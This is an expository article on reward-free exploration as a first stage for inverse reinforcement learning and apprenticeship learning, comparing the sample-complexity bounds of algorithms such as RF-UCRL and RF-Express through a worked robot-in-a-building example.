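# Reward-free exploration as a first stage for inverse reinforcement learning and apprenticeship learning

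## What problem do the two stages solve?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to make a sequence of decisions that collects as much reward as possible. The standard theory assumes that the reward is given as a function that assigns a number to each situation and action. For many tasks, nobody can write that function down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving as their example. A driver trades off speed, following distance, choice of lane and many other factors. Although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, they did not believe they could state how much weight each factor should get. It is easier to show a learner how to drive, so a family of methods learns from recordings of an expert instead of a given reward.

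Those recordings leave a second gap in the learner's knowledge, because they show what happens on the road when someone drives well and very little of what happens otherwise. A learner with no simulator has to find that out by acting. One way to handle both difficulties is to explore first, with no reward in mind, until the learner can predict the consequences of its actions, and only then turn to the demonstrations.

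### States, policies and occupancy

Most of the theory concerns environments with few enough states and actions to list in full. The environment is modeled as a Markov decision process without reward, which has S states, A actions, a start state, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a, h). P(s′ | s, a, h) is the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s at step h. An episode runs for H steps, where H is called the horizon, and then the environment resets. A policy assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state at every step.

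Adding a reward function r(s, a, h), with values between 0 and 1, makes it possible to score policies. The value of a policy is its average total reward per episode, so it lies between 0 and H. Some papers allow rewards from −1 to 1, which changes only constants.

The occupancy measure d(s, a, h) of a policy is the probability that the policy is in state s and takes action a at step h. If a policy has a 40% chance of taking some action worth 1 at step 3, that action contributes 0.4 to its value. Summing such contributions over all states, actions and steps gives

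V = Σ d(s, a, h) · r(s, a, h).

This identity separates the learner's behavior from the reward. The occupancy depends on the policy and the transitions but not on the reward, and the value is linear in both the occupancy and the reward.

The running example is a robot in a building with S = 20 states (rooms), A = 4 actions (moves) and H = 10 steps per episode. The allowed error ε is 0.5, a twentieth of the highest possible value. Even this small example has H·S·A = 800 combinations of step, state and action, each with its own probability distribution over next rooms. Sample counts for the example omit constants and logarithms, including the logarithm through which the permitted failure probability δ usually enters. They therefore show only scaling, not the number of runs a real robot would need.

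### Explaining the expert and matching the expert

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In this form, the problem has no unique answer. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, give the simplest example, a reward that is zero everywhere. All policies are equally good under this reward, so every expert is optimal.

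Less trivial rewards cause the same problem. Suppose the expert turns left at a fork. A reward of 1 for left and 0 for right explains the choice, and so does 1 for left and 0.9 for right. These rewards differ in how bad a right turn would be, and more data of the same kind cannot show which is correct because the expert never turns right. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the reward stays unidentified even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, an observation they trace to Russell in 1998.

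In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) sort the responses to this problem by what each adds to the demonstrations. Some methods use a rule of thumb to choose one of the rewards that fit, such as the one that separates the expert's policy from others by the widest margin. Others use more information, such as demonstrations from several environments or an expert's comparisons between behaviours. A more recent line of work instead tries to recover the feasible reward set, meaning all rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal. This version of the problem has a definite answer, and the theory of how many samples are needed is most developed for it.

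Apprenticeship learning asks for less. The learner needs only a policy with a small imitation gap, which is the expert's value minus the learner's value under the true, unknown reward. Write dᴱ for the expert's occupancy and d for the learner's. Then

imitation gap = Σ (dᴱ − d) · r ≤ Σ |dᴱ − d|,

because no reward exceeds 1 in size. A learner that comes close to the expert's occupancy therefore comes close to the expert's value under every bounded reward at once, the true one included, and never has to find out which one that is. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm exploits a version of this fact. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as whether the car has just hit another, so that matching the expert's average feature totals is enough. Their method does guess at rewards along the way, but the guarantee does not depend on the guesses being right, nor on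 the expert being optimal.

Apprenticeship learning is enough if the only goal is to perform the task. Recovering the reward is useful for interpreting the expert's behaviour or for transferring the task to a different environment, where the old policy may no longer work.

### Why unknown transitions block both goals

To match the expert's occupancy, the learner must know the occupancy of its own candidate policies. It can compute this one step at a time, since the probability of being in s′ at step h + 1 is the sum of d(s, a, h) · P(s′ | s, a, h) over all s and a. This calculation requires the transition probabilities P. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm assumes a subroutine that finds an optimal policy for any reward, and that subroutine needs either the transitions or a way to sample them.

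Inverse reinforcement learning needs exploration because whether a reward explains the expert's behavior depends on where the untaken actions lead, which demonstrations don't show. Suppose a robot's expert always walks past a certain door, and a candidate reward gives 1 for each step spent in the laundry room and 0 elsewhere. If the laundry room is behind that door, the expert is passing up reward and the candidate is wrong. If no route leads to the laundry room, every policy scores zero, so the expert's behavior is still optimal and the candidate remains possible. The demonstrations are identical in both cases, so the robot needs exploration data to distinguish them.

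The learner therefore uses both demonstrations, which are episodes recorded from the expert, and interaction episodes, which it runs itself. Lazzati and colleagues count separately how many of each an algorithm needs, and there are good reasons not to add the two numbers. Interaction episodes give no information about what the expert would do, however many the learner runs. Demonstrations give information about both the expert and the environment, but only along the paths the expert takes.

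Demonstrations take up an expert's time, while interaction may take little effort in a simulator but can wreck physical hardware. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, report that the first crash in their autonomous-helicopter work happened during exploration. A human pilot was pushing the controls through their full range to probe the flight envelope, and the strain made the rotor head break up in mid-air.

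### Copying the expert with no interaction

The natural baseline is behavioural cloning, which requires no interaction with the environment. The learner copies the expert's action in every state that appears in the demonstrations and acts arbitrarily elsewhere. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) worked out how much worse this learner performs than the expert when the expert is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in a given state at a given step.

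Suppose the expert visits a state at a given step with probability p. All N demonstrations miss that state at that step with probability (1 − p)^N, so it adds p(1 − p)^N to the expected chance of meeting an unrecorded state. This product is never more than 1/N, so the chance is at most S/N over S states and at most SH/N over H steps. The learner behaves exactly like the expert until it meets its first unrecorded state, after which it may be lost for the rest of the episode and miss up to H in reward. The expected imitation gap is therefore at most about SH²/N, where one factor of H comes from the number of steps at which the learner can get lost and the other from the reward it can then miss. Reducing the gap to ε takes about H²S/ε demonstrations.

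In the running example, that is 4,000 demonstrations. With that many, the learner has at most a 0.5% chance per step of meeting an unrecorded room, and so at most a 5% chance per episode. The maximum value is 10, so the expected loss is at most 5% of 10, which is the permitted 0.5.

The bound does not depend on the number of actions, and it grows by only a logarithmic factor if the expert randomises. Rajaraman and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on SH²/N by more than a constant factor in the worst case, even if it runs the N episodes itself and can ask the expert what to do in every state it reaches. Cloning is therefore a stronger baseline than its reputation for compounding errors suggests.

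The lower bound applies to learners that have seen N episodes in all and know nothing else about the transitions. For a learner that knows the transitions exactly, the same paper gives an algorithm, MIMIC-MD, with a gap of about SH^(3/2)/N. It still copies the expert wherever it has a record. For the rest, it uses half of the demonstrations to estimate how often the expert visits states that the other half missed. Because it knows the transitions, it can then pick a policy that visits those states equally often. This reduces the number of demonstrations needed in the example by a factor of √H, or roughly three, to about 1,300. Cloning also does not recover the reward, since it produces only a policy.

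### Learning the transitions from demonstrations

If knowing the transitions helps, the learner might try to estimate them from the demonstrations it already has. Syed and Schapire (2007) sketched a way to do this in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*. Their learner uses its estimates only for state-action pairs that the expert visits often. It models every other pair as leading to a "dead state", a deliberately pessimistic assumption that discourages plans that stray from the demonstrations.

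The method works given enough demonstrations, but its guarantee requires a very large number of them. This follows in part from the Simulation Lemma in Abbeel and Ng's 2005 paper. Suppose the estimated transitions are within ε′ of the truth on some set of state-action pairs, and a policy leaves that set with probability at most η. Then, for rewards up to 1, the error in the policy's estimated value is at most H²ε′ + Hη. Keeping this error near ε requires ε′ of about ε/H² and η of about ε/H.

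By the estimate Abbeel and Ng use, learning a distribution over S outcomes to within ε′ takes about S²/ε′² visits, which is H⁴S²/ε² here. The learner can ignore rare combinations of state, action and step as long as their probabilities add up to no more than η. There are HSA combinations, so it must learn every one that the expert visits with probability above η/(HSA), which is ε/(H²SA) here. A combination at that threshold appears about once in H²SA/ε demonstrations, so visiting it H⁴S²/ε² times takes about H⁶S³A/ε³ demonstrations.

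Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) list that as the dominant term for Syed and Schapire's method, which they call GTAL, in *Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions*. For Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching method, which they call FEM, the dominant term is H⁸S³A/ε⁵. They converted the older bounds from a setting in which episodes never end and later rewards count for less.

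| Method, with no interaction | Demonstrations needed | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | H²S/ε | 4,000 |
| MIMIC-MD, transitions known in advance | H^(3/2)S/ε | about 1,300 |
| GTAL, transitions estimated from demonstrations | H²S/ε² + H⁶S³A/ε³ | about 3 × 10¹¹ |
| FEM, transitions estimated from demonstrations | H²S/ε² + H⁸S³A/ε⁵ | about 10¹⁴ |

The last two rows are upper bounds, and a sharper analysis might shrink them considerably. The FEM row is also something of a reconstruction. In Abbeel and Ng's own 2005 proposal for unknown transitions, the learner tries its best current policy on the real system, adds the resulting data to its model and repeats until it performs about as well as the teacher. It also knows the reward. Estimating the transitions was supposed to save demonstrations, but under these guarantees it requires tens of millions of times more of them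 than cloning, which ignores the transitions. As the multiplication shows, it needs so many because the learner has to wait for the expert to reach rarely visited places and can't control where the expert goes.

### Exploring first

A learner that runs its own episodes can try actions the expert never takes, as often as it needs to. In the two-stage reduction, it does this before using the demonstrations. The first stage is reward-free exploration, which continues until the learned model is good enough to plan a near-optimal policy for any reward specified later. In the second stage, a method designed for known transitions uses the demonstrations and treats the learned model as the true environment.

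Xu and colleagues proved that a reward-free first stage works for apprenticeship learning and reduces the number of demonstrations needed to about H^(3/2)S/ε, the same as when the transitions are known. Zhao and colleagues built an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm on the same kind of first stage. In exchange, the learner needs more interaction with the environment, possibly much more, because preparing for every possible reward means exploring parts of the environment that are irrelevant to both the expert's behavior and the true reward. The alternative, demonstration-guided exploration, uses the expert's demonstrations from the start to decide where to explore.

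## How does an agent explore without a reward?

In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) stated the aim of reward-free exploration as a formal guarantee and gave an algorithm that meets it.

They split the work into two phases. In the exploration phase, the learner runs some number of episodes and records the states it visits and the actions it takes, without seeing any reward. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function and must compute a good policy from the recorded data alone. Write V(π, r) for the true value of policy π under reward r, π* for the best policy under r, and π̂ for the policy the learner plans. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

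V(π*, r) − V(π̂, r) ≤ ε for every reward r at once.

The guarantee is demanding because one successful exploration phase must cover all rewards at once, including those an adversary picks after seeing the data. If each reward had its own separate chance δ of failure, someone who tried thousands of rewards would probably find one that failed. A learner that infers rewards from demonstrations needs the stronger guarantee because it can't know in advance which candidates it will test.

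### Predicting the value of every policy

Jin and colleagues' algorithm and its two best-known successors all reach the guarantee through a property that Xu and colleagues call uniform policy evaluation. Let V̂(π, r) be the value that the learned model predicts for policy π under reward r. The property requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|V̂(π, r) − V(π, r)| ≤ ε for every policy π and every reward r.

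Accurate prediction leads to good planning by a short argument. Suppose that the predictions are within ε/2 of the truth, and that π̂ is the best policy according to the learned model. Then

V(π*, r) ≤ V̂(π*, r) + ε/2 ≤ V̂(π̂, r) + ε/2 ≤ V(π̂, r) + ε.

The first and last steps use the accuracy of the predictions, and the middle one holds because no policy has a higher value than π̂ in the learned model. At worst, the model underestimates the value of the truly best policy by ε/2 and overestimates that of the chosen one by ε/2, for a total error of ε. If the planner finds only an approximately best policy in the model, its error adds to this total.

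The converse is false. If an environment has only one action in each state, there is only one policy, and it is optimal under every reward. A learner can then satisfy Jin and colleagues' guarantee without exploring, but its predictions of how much reward that policy collects could be badly wrong. This matters for the second stage of the reduction, where the learner may have to evaluate policies that are not optimal for any reward it has.

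### Why some states can stay unknown

When some state is very hard to reach, an agent cannot make its predictions accurate by learning every transition probability equally well. Jin and colleagues give an example with five states. The agent can never reach one of them, and it reaches another with a probability of at most one in a million, whatever it does. Collecting even 100 visits to the rarely reached state would take about 100 million episodes.

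A state that the agent can hardly reach contributes very little to the value of any policy. Jin and colleagues call a state at a given step significant if some policy reaches it with probability at least θ. There are at most S insignificant states at each of H steps, so any policy meets one with probability at most HSθ. Even if the model is completely wrong about what follows these states, the Simulation Lemma limits the resulting error in any policy's value to H times that probability, or H²Sθ. Setting θ to ε/(2SH²) keeps this part of the error to at most ε/2.

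For the robot in the running example, θ is 1 in 8,000. If no policy can bring the robot to the boiler room at step 7 more often than that, the robot does not need to learn about leaving the room at that step. This argument relies on each reward being capped at 1. If a state reached one time in a million could carry a penalty of a million, ignoring it could do harm.

### Rewarding arrival at each state in turn

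The significant states still need enough visits, and acting at random is a poor way to get them because a random walk can take exponentially long to reach a far corner. Jin and colleagues instead invent rewards. For each state s and step h, their algorithm does the following:

1. It sets a reward of 1 for being in s at step h and 0 for everything else. The value of a policy under this reward is exactly its probability of reaching s at step h.
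2. It runs EULER, an existing reinforcement learning algorithm, on the invented reward for a fixed number of episodes and keeps every policy that EULER tried.
3. It changes those policies so that they choose uniformly among all actions when they arrive in s at step h.

The learner then pools the policies for all SH targets. To collect data, it runs a policy drawn at random from the pool in each episode. It estimates the transition probabilities by counting, and plans in the resulting model once it has a reward.

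The pool covers the environment well. With enough episodes, the policies kept for a significant target reach it, on average, at least half as often as the best possible policy. Choosing uniformly among A actions costs a factor of A, and sharing the data collection among SH targets costs a factor of SH. So if d is the occupancy of any policy whatever and μ is the occupancy of the pool,

d(s, a, h) / μ(s, a, h) ≤ 2SAH

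for every significant state s at step h and every action a. In the running example, the limit is 1,600. If some policy would take a given action in a given room at a given step 16% of the time, at least one data-collection episode in 10,000 shows what happens there. EULER suits this job because its error shrinks when the best achievable value is small, as it is when the target is hard to reach.

The whole procedure needs about H⁵S²A/ε² + H⁷S⁴A/ε episodes. The second term comes from running EULER separately for every target. Jin and colleagues treat it as lower-order because it grows more slowly as ε shrinks, but for the robot it is about 13 trillion, while the first term is 640 million. The first term is larger only when ε is below 1/(S²H²), which is 1/40,000 for the robot.

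### Going where the predictions may be worst

A learner could avoid those separate runs by tracking, after each episode, where its predictions might still be wrong. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) introduces RF-UCRL, an algorithm based on this idea that adapts a method Claude-Nicolas Fiechter proposed in 1994 for a single reward.

Suppose that the learner has taken action a in state s at step h on n occasions. Its prediction of the reward still to come can go wrong in two ways. The estimated probabilities for the next state may be off, and the predictions from the next state onward may be off too. At most H − h reward remains after step h, so the first error is at most H − h times the total difference between the estimated and true probabilities. With high probability that difference is at most √(2β/n), where β is a confidence term that grows with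 log(1/δ) and with S times the logarithm of n. The second error is an average of the errors at the next step. Taking the worst case over actions gives an upper bound E that the learner can compute backward from the end of the episode:

E(s, a, h) = min{ H − h, (H − h)·√(2β/n) + Σ P̂(s′ | s, a, h) · maxᵦ E(s′, b, h + 1) }.

Here P̂ is the learned model, the sum is over next states s′, and the maximum is over actions b. The bound is zero at the last step, because no later state can affect the reward. It takes its maximum value, H − h, for any action the learner has never tried. E bounds the prediction error for every policy under every reward, even though the formula contains no reward.

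In each episode, the learner takes the action with the largest E in every state it reaches. It stops when the largest E at the start state is at most ε/2. This stopping rule ensures uniform policy evaluation at the accuracy required for the planning argument.

A three-room version of the robot's building shows how this works. The robot starts in the hall, can go left or right, and has three steps per episode. Fix β at 18, which is about the right size for these visit counts, so that √(2β/n) is 6/√n. After 5,000 episodes, the records look like this:

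| Step | Room | Move | Visits | Next room in the records | Error bound E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Kitchen | left | 3,600 | any | 0.10 |
| 2 | Kitchen | right | 900 | any | 0.20 |
| 2 | Laundry | left | 400 | any | 0.30 |
| 2 | Laundry | right | 100 | any | 0.60 |
| 1 | Hall | left | 2,500 | kitchen always | 0.44 |
| 1 | Hall | right | 2,500 | kitchen 80%, laundry 20% | 0.52 |

At step 2, only one reward remains and the later bound is zero, so each entry is 6/√n. At step 1, two rewards remain, so each move from the hall starts with 2 × 6/√2,500 = 0.24. Going left always leads to the kitchen, whose larger bound is 0.20, for a total of 0.44. Going right adds 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.28, for a total of 0.52.

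The robot therefore goes right next. It has tried both moves equally often, but going right sometimes leads to the laundry, which it has explored less. There it goes right again, because that move has only 100 visits. With ε at 0.5, it can stop when the largest bound at the start is 0.25 or less. If all the visit counts grew in proportion, that would take about 21,600 episodes.

Kaufmann and colleagues proved that RF-UCRL needs about H⁴S²A/ε² episodes for a fixed δ, with no large additional term. They also simulated it on a chain of 31 states. The agent started in the middle and chose to move left or right at each of 20 steps, but moved in the opposite direction 10% of the time. A random agent failed to reach the ends of the chain, while RF-UCRL explored all of it. When a reward was then placed at the right-hand end, RF-UCRL estimated the best achievable value almost as accurately as a comparison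 agent that could sample any state and action directly.

This is encouraging, but the version they ran omits the cap of H − h because the algorithm worked better in practice without it. They left Jin and colleagues' algorithm out of the comparison because its settings include constants that the theory does not specify.

### Saving a factor of H

RF-UCRL's bound is looser than necessary for long episodes. It is based on the worst case at each step, where the next state determines all the remaining reward. That can happen at one step, but not at every step of the same episode. For example, if the first move determines whether the robot collects 1 at every later step or nothing at all, the later moves don't affect the reward.

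Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2020), in *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning*, exploited this in their algorithm RF-Express. The error in an estimated average after n visits is roughly √(variance/n), where the variance is that of the value of the next state. Along an episode, the expected variances of the individual steps add up to the variance of the total reward, which is at most H² because the total lies between 0 and H. If each step has about n visits, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

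Σ √(varianceₕ / n) ≤ √(Σ varianceₕ) · √(H/n) ≤ H·√(H/n).

RF-UCRL's analysis instead gives about H²/√n. Setting each expression equal to ε and solving for n gives H⁴/ε² for RF-UCRL and H³/ε² for the earlier expression, which is smaller by a factor of H.

There is an obstacle, since the variances depend on the reward, which the learner does not have during exploration. Ménard and colleagues get around it by using only the limit of H², which holds for every reward. What remains is a sum of terms proportional to 1/n, and the learner can compute that without a reward:

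W(s, a, h) = min{ H, 15H²β/n + (1 + 1/H) · Σ P̂(s′ | s, a, h) · maxᵦ W(s′, b, h + 1) }.

As before, the learner takes the action with the largest W in each state. It stops when the largest W at the start state satisfies 3e√W + W ≤ ε/2, where e is about 2.718. The square root appears because W behaves like a squared error, which is also why the bonus for rarely tried actions is proportional to 1/n rather than the usual 1/√n. The 1/n bonus falls faster after each visit, so the learner moves on sooner to actions it has tried less. W also limits how much the model's predicted episodes can differ, as whole sequences, from real ones, so the learner in effect picks the policy for which that difference might be greatest.

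RF-Express needs about H³S²A/ε² episodes for a fixed δ. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) still describes this rate as optimal when the number of possible rewards is at least exponential in S.

This does not make RF-Express faster on small problems. In the three-room example, with β again at 18, the stopping rule requires W to fall to about 0.0009 at the start. The bonus for a move from the hall is 2,430/n, so the agent must try each of the two moves at least 2.6 million times, which takes more than 5 million episodes. RF-UCRL could stop after about 21,600. The proven bounds show the same imbalance. RF-UCRL's bound has a constant of about 840, while RF-Express's has one of about 2.3 million, multiplied by the square of a logarithm that is at least 18. The analysis was meant to find the right power of H, and a sharper one could probably shrink these constants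 a lot. For now, RF-Express's advantage is in how the number of episodes needed grows with episode length, which is not a reason to choose it when episodes are short.

### One policy that covers all the others

RF-UCRL and RF-Express choose a new policy after every episode. In *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, Ridel and Cohen (2026) start by asking instead whether data from a single fixed policy could be good enough to evaluate all the others.

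One exploratory policy has the occupancy d* that maximises the sum of log d(s, a, h) over all combinations of state, action and step that some policy can reach. Halving the occupancy of a rare combination lowers this sum by as much as halving that of a common one, so maximising it requires visiting the rare combinations too.

Now take any other policy, with occupancy d. The learner could mix the two by following the other policy in a small fraction t of episodes, which gives the occupancy (1 − t)d* + t·d. Since d* is already the maximum, mixing in a little of d can't increase the sum of logarithms. The rate of change at t = 0 must therefore be zero or negative:

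Σ (d − d*) / d* ≤ 0.

The sum has at most SAH terms, and d*/d* is 1 in each of them, so

Σ d / d* ≤ SAH.

In Jin and colleagues' pool, each ratio is below 2SAH, whereas here the sum of all the ratios is at most SAH for every policy d. In the running example, the 800 ratios sum to at most 800.

To see how this controls the error in predicted values, suppose that the learner runs N episodes of the covering policy. It visits each combination about N·d* times, so its estimate there has an error of roughly 1/√(N·d*). Another policy meets that error in proportion to its own occupancy d. By Cauchy–Schwarz,

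Σ d / √(N·d*) ≤ √(Σ d) · √((1/N) · Σ d/d*) ≤ √(H · SAH/N),

because the occupancies add up to 1 at each of H steps. The error falls to ε when N is about H²SA/ε², or 32,000 episodes for the robot.

Ridel and Cohen offer this calculation as motivation, but it gives too few episodes for two reasons. First, it doesn't account for the value of the next state varying by much more than 1. Weighting each term by the variance, as in RF-Express, replaces the H in √(Σ d) with H² and raises N to H³SA/ε². Second, it includes only one estimated average per combination, as for a single reward. To be ready for every reward, the learner must estimate a whole distribution over S next states, which multiplies N by S. The result is H³S²A/ε², or 6.4 million, which is the number of data-collection episodes for which Ridel and Cohen prove the reward-free guarantee.

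The learner also has to find the covering policy without knowing the transitions. Jin and colleagues considered an earlier method that maximises a similar sum over states, and calculated that S⁵ samples would be enough for it to get useful coverage, though they did not claim that it needs so many. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, also chose their exploration policy by optimising a measure of coverage, but they had to rerun a learning algorithm at each round of the optimisation.

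Ridel and Cohen's method needs only one run. In each episode, it gives every combination an invented reward of 1/(c + visits so far), where c is a constant, and an online learning algorithm updates the policy in response. These rewards are largest for the least-visited combinations and approximate the slope of the logarithm. The average of all the policies from the run covers the environment nearly as well as d* does, except for combinations that it rarely visits. Any policy visits those combinations at most about ε/H times per episode in total. Each visit can distort the value by at most H, so together they distort it by at most about ε, which is also why Jin and colleagues' insignificant states are harmless.

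Finding the policy takes about H⁴S²A/ε episodes. When the later reward comes from a short list, the corresponding term in Li and colleagues' result is H⁶S⁴A⁴/ε. The table gives proven bounds on the number of episodes that full reward-free exploration needs for a fixed δ, again without constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Interaction episodes | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | H⁵S²A/ε² + H⁷S⁴A/ε | about 13 trillion |
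| RF-UCRL | H⁴S²A/ε² | 64 million |
| RF-Express | H³S²A/ε² | 6.4 million |
| Ridel and Cohen | H³S²A/ε² + H⁴S²A/ε | about 38 million |

The first three algorithms have uniform policy evaluation, as Xu and colleagues point out. Ridel and Cohen prove only that their planner finds a near-optimal policy once the reward is known. The planner subtracts a penalty from the predicted value of any action with little data behind it. Ridel and Cohen's coverage bound holds for every policy, so the same data may well be enough to evaluate every policy, but they do not prove this.

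## What does it cost to be ready for every reward?

RF-Express needs about 6.4 million episodes in the running example, and afterwards the robot can plan for any reward. With the reward given from the start, about 320,000 episodes would have been enough. The first figure is 20 times the second, and 20 is the number of rooms. A better algorithm would not remove this factor, because the best possible guarantees for the two tasks also differ by the number of rooms.

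Reward-agnostic exploration lies between the two. The learner sees no reward while it explores, but the later reward comes from a short list fixed in advance. The table compares the tasks by their minimax rates, meaning the number of episodes the best algorithm needs in the hardest environment, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

| Task | What the learner may face later | Minimax rate | Running example |
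|---|---|---|---|
| Known-reward exploration | One reward, given at the start | H³SA/ε² | 320,000 |
| Reward-agnostic exploration | Any reward on a short fixed list | H³SA/ε², for small ε | 320,000 |
| Reward-free exploration | Any reward at all | H³S²A/ε² | 6.4 million |

If the list of possible rewards is short, exploring without seeing the reward therefore takes little more data than exploring with a known reward. Jin and colleagues had left open whether this was possible, and Li and colleagues showed that it was. Their algorithm reaches the known-reward rate, and no algorithm can do better, because a list with a single known reward is the easiest case.

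The condition that ε is small matters in practice. Even with Ridel and Cohen's more efficient way of finding an exploration policy, the bound for a short list is H³SA/ε² + H⁴S²A/ε. For the robot, the second term alone is 32 million episodes, more than RF-Express needs to prepare for every reward. Going by these bounds, the short list needs fewer episodes only when ε is below about 0.095. Ridel and Cohen acknowledge that a gap remains at low accuracy.

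### One average or a whole distribution

To plan, the robot needs to know how good each action's consequences are on average. For action a in room s at step h, this is

Σ P(s′ | s, a, h) · V(s′),

where V(s′) is the most reward the robot can expect to collect from room s′ onward. If someone fixes the reward before exploration starts, V is a fixed list of S numbers. It depends on the reward and the true transitions, but not on what the robot happens to record. The robot can then get the average right without getting each probability right, because errors in the separate probabilities largely cancel. After n visits, the error is about the spread of V divided by √n, however many rooms there are.

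If an action leads to each of the 20 rooms with probability 5% and the robot has tried it 400 times, the recorded share of each room is typically off by about 0.9 percentage points. For a reward, fixed in advance, that is 1 in half of the rooms and 0 in the others, the true average is 0.5 and the robot's estimate is typically off by 0.02.

An adversary who knows the true probabilities and sees the records can cause a larger error by setting the reward to 1 in the rooms that came up more often than expected and to 0 in the rest. The errors then all push the estimate up, making it too high by about 0.087. The robot would need 19 times as many visits to bring that error back to 0.02.

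As in RF-UCRL's error bound, for the worst choice of V, the error is proportional to the total difference between the estimated and true probabilities. That total scales as √(S/n), so keeping it below a fixed level requires a number of visits n proportional to S, which explains the extra factor of S in the reward-free rate.

Counting rewards leads to the same factor. If the list has m rewards, the learner can divide its permitted failure probability δ equally among them. The number of episodes depends on δ only through log(1/δ), so replacing δ with δ/m adds log m to the logarithm in the bound. Li and colleagues extend their guarantee from one reward to many in this way. There are 2^S ways to assign a reward of 0 or 1 to each of S rooms, and the logarithm of 2^S is about 0.7·S. A list long enough to stand in for every reward therefore multiplies the number of episodes by about S.

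Lazzati and colleagues put the dividing line where the logarithm of the number of rewards exceeds S. For 20 rooms, that is about 485 million rewards. The logarithm of one million is about 14, so in such a small building, preparing for a list of one million rewards saves little over preparing for every reward. In a building with 2,000 rooms, the same list could save a factor of more than 100.

The saving also depends on exploring once for the whole list. A learner that ran a known-reward algorithm separately would need 320,000 episodes for each entry. For 20 rewards, that is 6.4 million episodes, the same number needed to explore once for every reward.

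### The environment that forces the price

Jin and colleagues constructed an environment in which every algorithm incurs the factor S, so no cleverer way of learning can avoid it in every environment. The argument above does not establish this on its own.

The construction begins with a single room. Every action there leads to one of 2n final rooms, where the robot stays until the episode ends. Each action reaches each final room with a probability within ε/2n of 1/2n, so the actions are almost identical. The reward, which is revealed later, differs between final rooms. To choose well, the robot must know which action is slightly more likely to reach the rooms with higher rewards.

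If the robot can choose well for exponentially many such rewards, an observer could reconstruct each action's leanings, roughly n bits per action, from the robot's choices. A single visit reveals only about ε² bits because the probabilities are close to uniform. The robot therefore needs about n/ε² visits for each action and nA/ε² in total. Jin and colleagues point out that the usual lower bounds get their factor of S from the number of states whose transitions the learner must estimate. Here only one state has unknown transitions, and the factor comes from the number of states they can lead to.

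The full construction has both kinds. It places n of these rooms at the ends of a binary tree of corridors that the robot already knows how to navigate, and all n rooms lead to the same 2n final rooms. A reward of 1 for reaching one end of the tree forces any near-optimal policy to go there and then choose well. That reward could be at any of the n ends, so the robot must learn about all of them, and each episode visits only one. This multiplies the number of episodes needed by n, to n²A/ε². The number of rooms, S, is about 4n, so this is S²A/ε² up to a constant.

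The final rooms also give a reward at every remaining step. A poor choice then loses about H times as much reward, so the robot has to estimate the probabilities to within ε/H instead of ε. This gives a lower bound of H²S²A/ε² episodes, or 640,000 in the running example. The bound holds even for algorithms that fail half the time and when the transitions and rewards are the same at every step.

### The last factor of H

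This lower bound was a factor of H below the H³S²A/ε² that RF-Express achieves. Li and colleagues wrote that the lower bound was widely conjectured to rise by a factor of H when the transitions can differ from step to step. Lazzati and colleagues have proved this, as have Ridel and Cohen.

In Ridel and Cohen's proof, the robot can also wait at the root of the tree for as long as it likes, and the probabilities at the ends of the tree are different and unrelated at every step. If the robot leaves the root at step 3, it then gets stuck in a final room, so it learns something about the transitions at only one later step. The robot earns reward by waiting until a particular step and then leaving immediately. It doesn't know that step in advance, so it has to learn about H/4 separate copies of Jin and colleagues' environment. Each episode provides data on only one copy, which multiplies the number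 of episodes needed by H.

Lazzati and colleagues combine two families of hard environments to get a bound of H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε², which also grows as the permitted failure probability δ shrinks. Ridel and Cohen fix the failure probability at one half and bound the expected number of episodes. They require ε to be at most 1/5 and at most H/48, S to be at least a constant times log A, and A to be at least a constant times log S. Jin and colleagues instead require H to be at least a constant times log S. The robot needs about log S steps to cross the tree, so a condition on H seems necessary for Ridel and Cohen's result too.

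The running example's ε of 0.5 is outside this range. At an ε of 0.2, the rates give 2 million episodes for a known reward and 40 million to be ready for every reward, so the ratio is still 20.

Ridel and Cohen say their result settles Li and colleagues' conjecture and is, to their knowledge, the first tight bound of its kind. They do not cite Lazzati and colleagues, who stated the same rate in 2024. The two proofs give separate grounds for believing the rate.

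The extra factor of H disappears if the transitions are the same at every step and the learner knows this. Ridel and Cohen report that an algorithm by Zhang, Du and Ji then needs about H²S²A/ε² episodes. Doors in an ordinary building work the same way at step 9 as at step 2, so a robot that used this fact could need a tenth as many episodes. The number of episodes needed for a known reward also falls by a factor of H, to H²SA/ε², so preparing for every reward still takes S times as many episodes.

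### Does a reward learner need to be ready for everything?

These lower bounds rely on exponentially many possible rewards. A learner working from demonstrations will consider far fewer, so it might need only the reward-agnostic guarantee, which takes fewer samples.

The guarantee, however, applies to rewards generated independently of the exploration data, and an apprenticeship learner's guesses usually depend on those data. Suppose the learner compares how often the expert visits each room with how often its model predicts that its own policy will, then guesses a reward that favors the rooms the expert visits more. Part of the difference is real, but part comes from errors in the model. In the example with 400 visits, the demonstrations follow the true 5% probabilities while the model follows the records. If a room came up too rarely in the records, the expert therefore appears to prefer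 it, and the learner's next guess favors it. Much like the adversary, the learner ends up choosing rewards for which its model is especially wrong.

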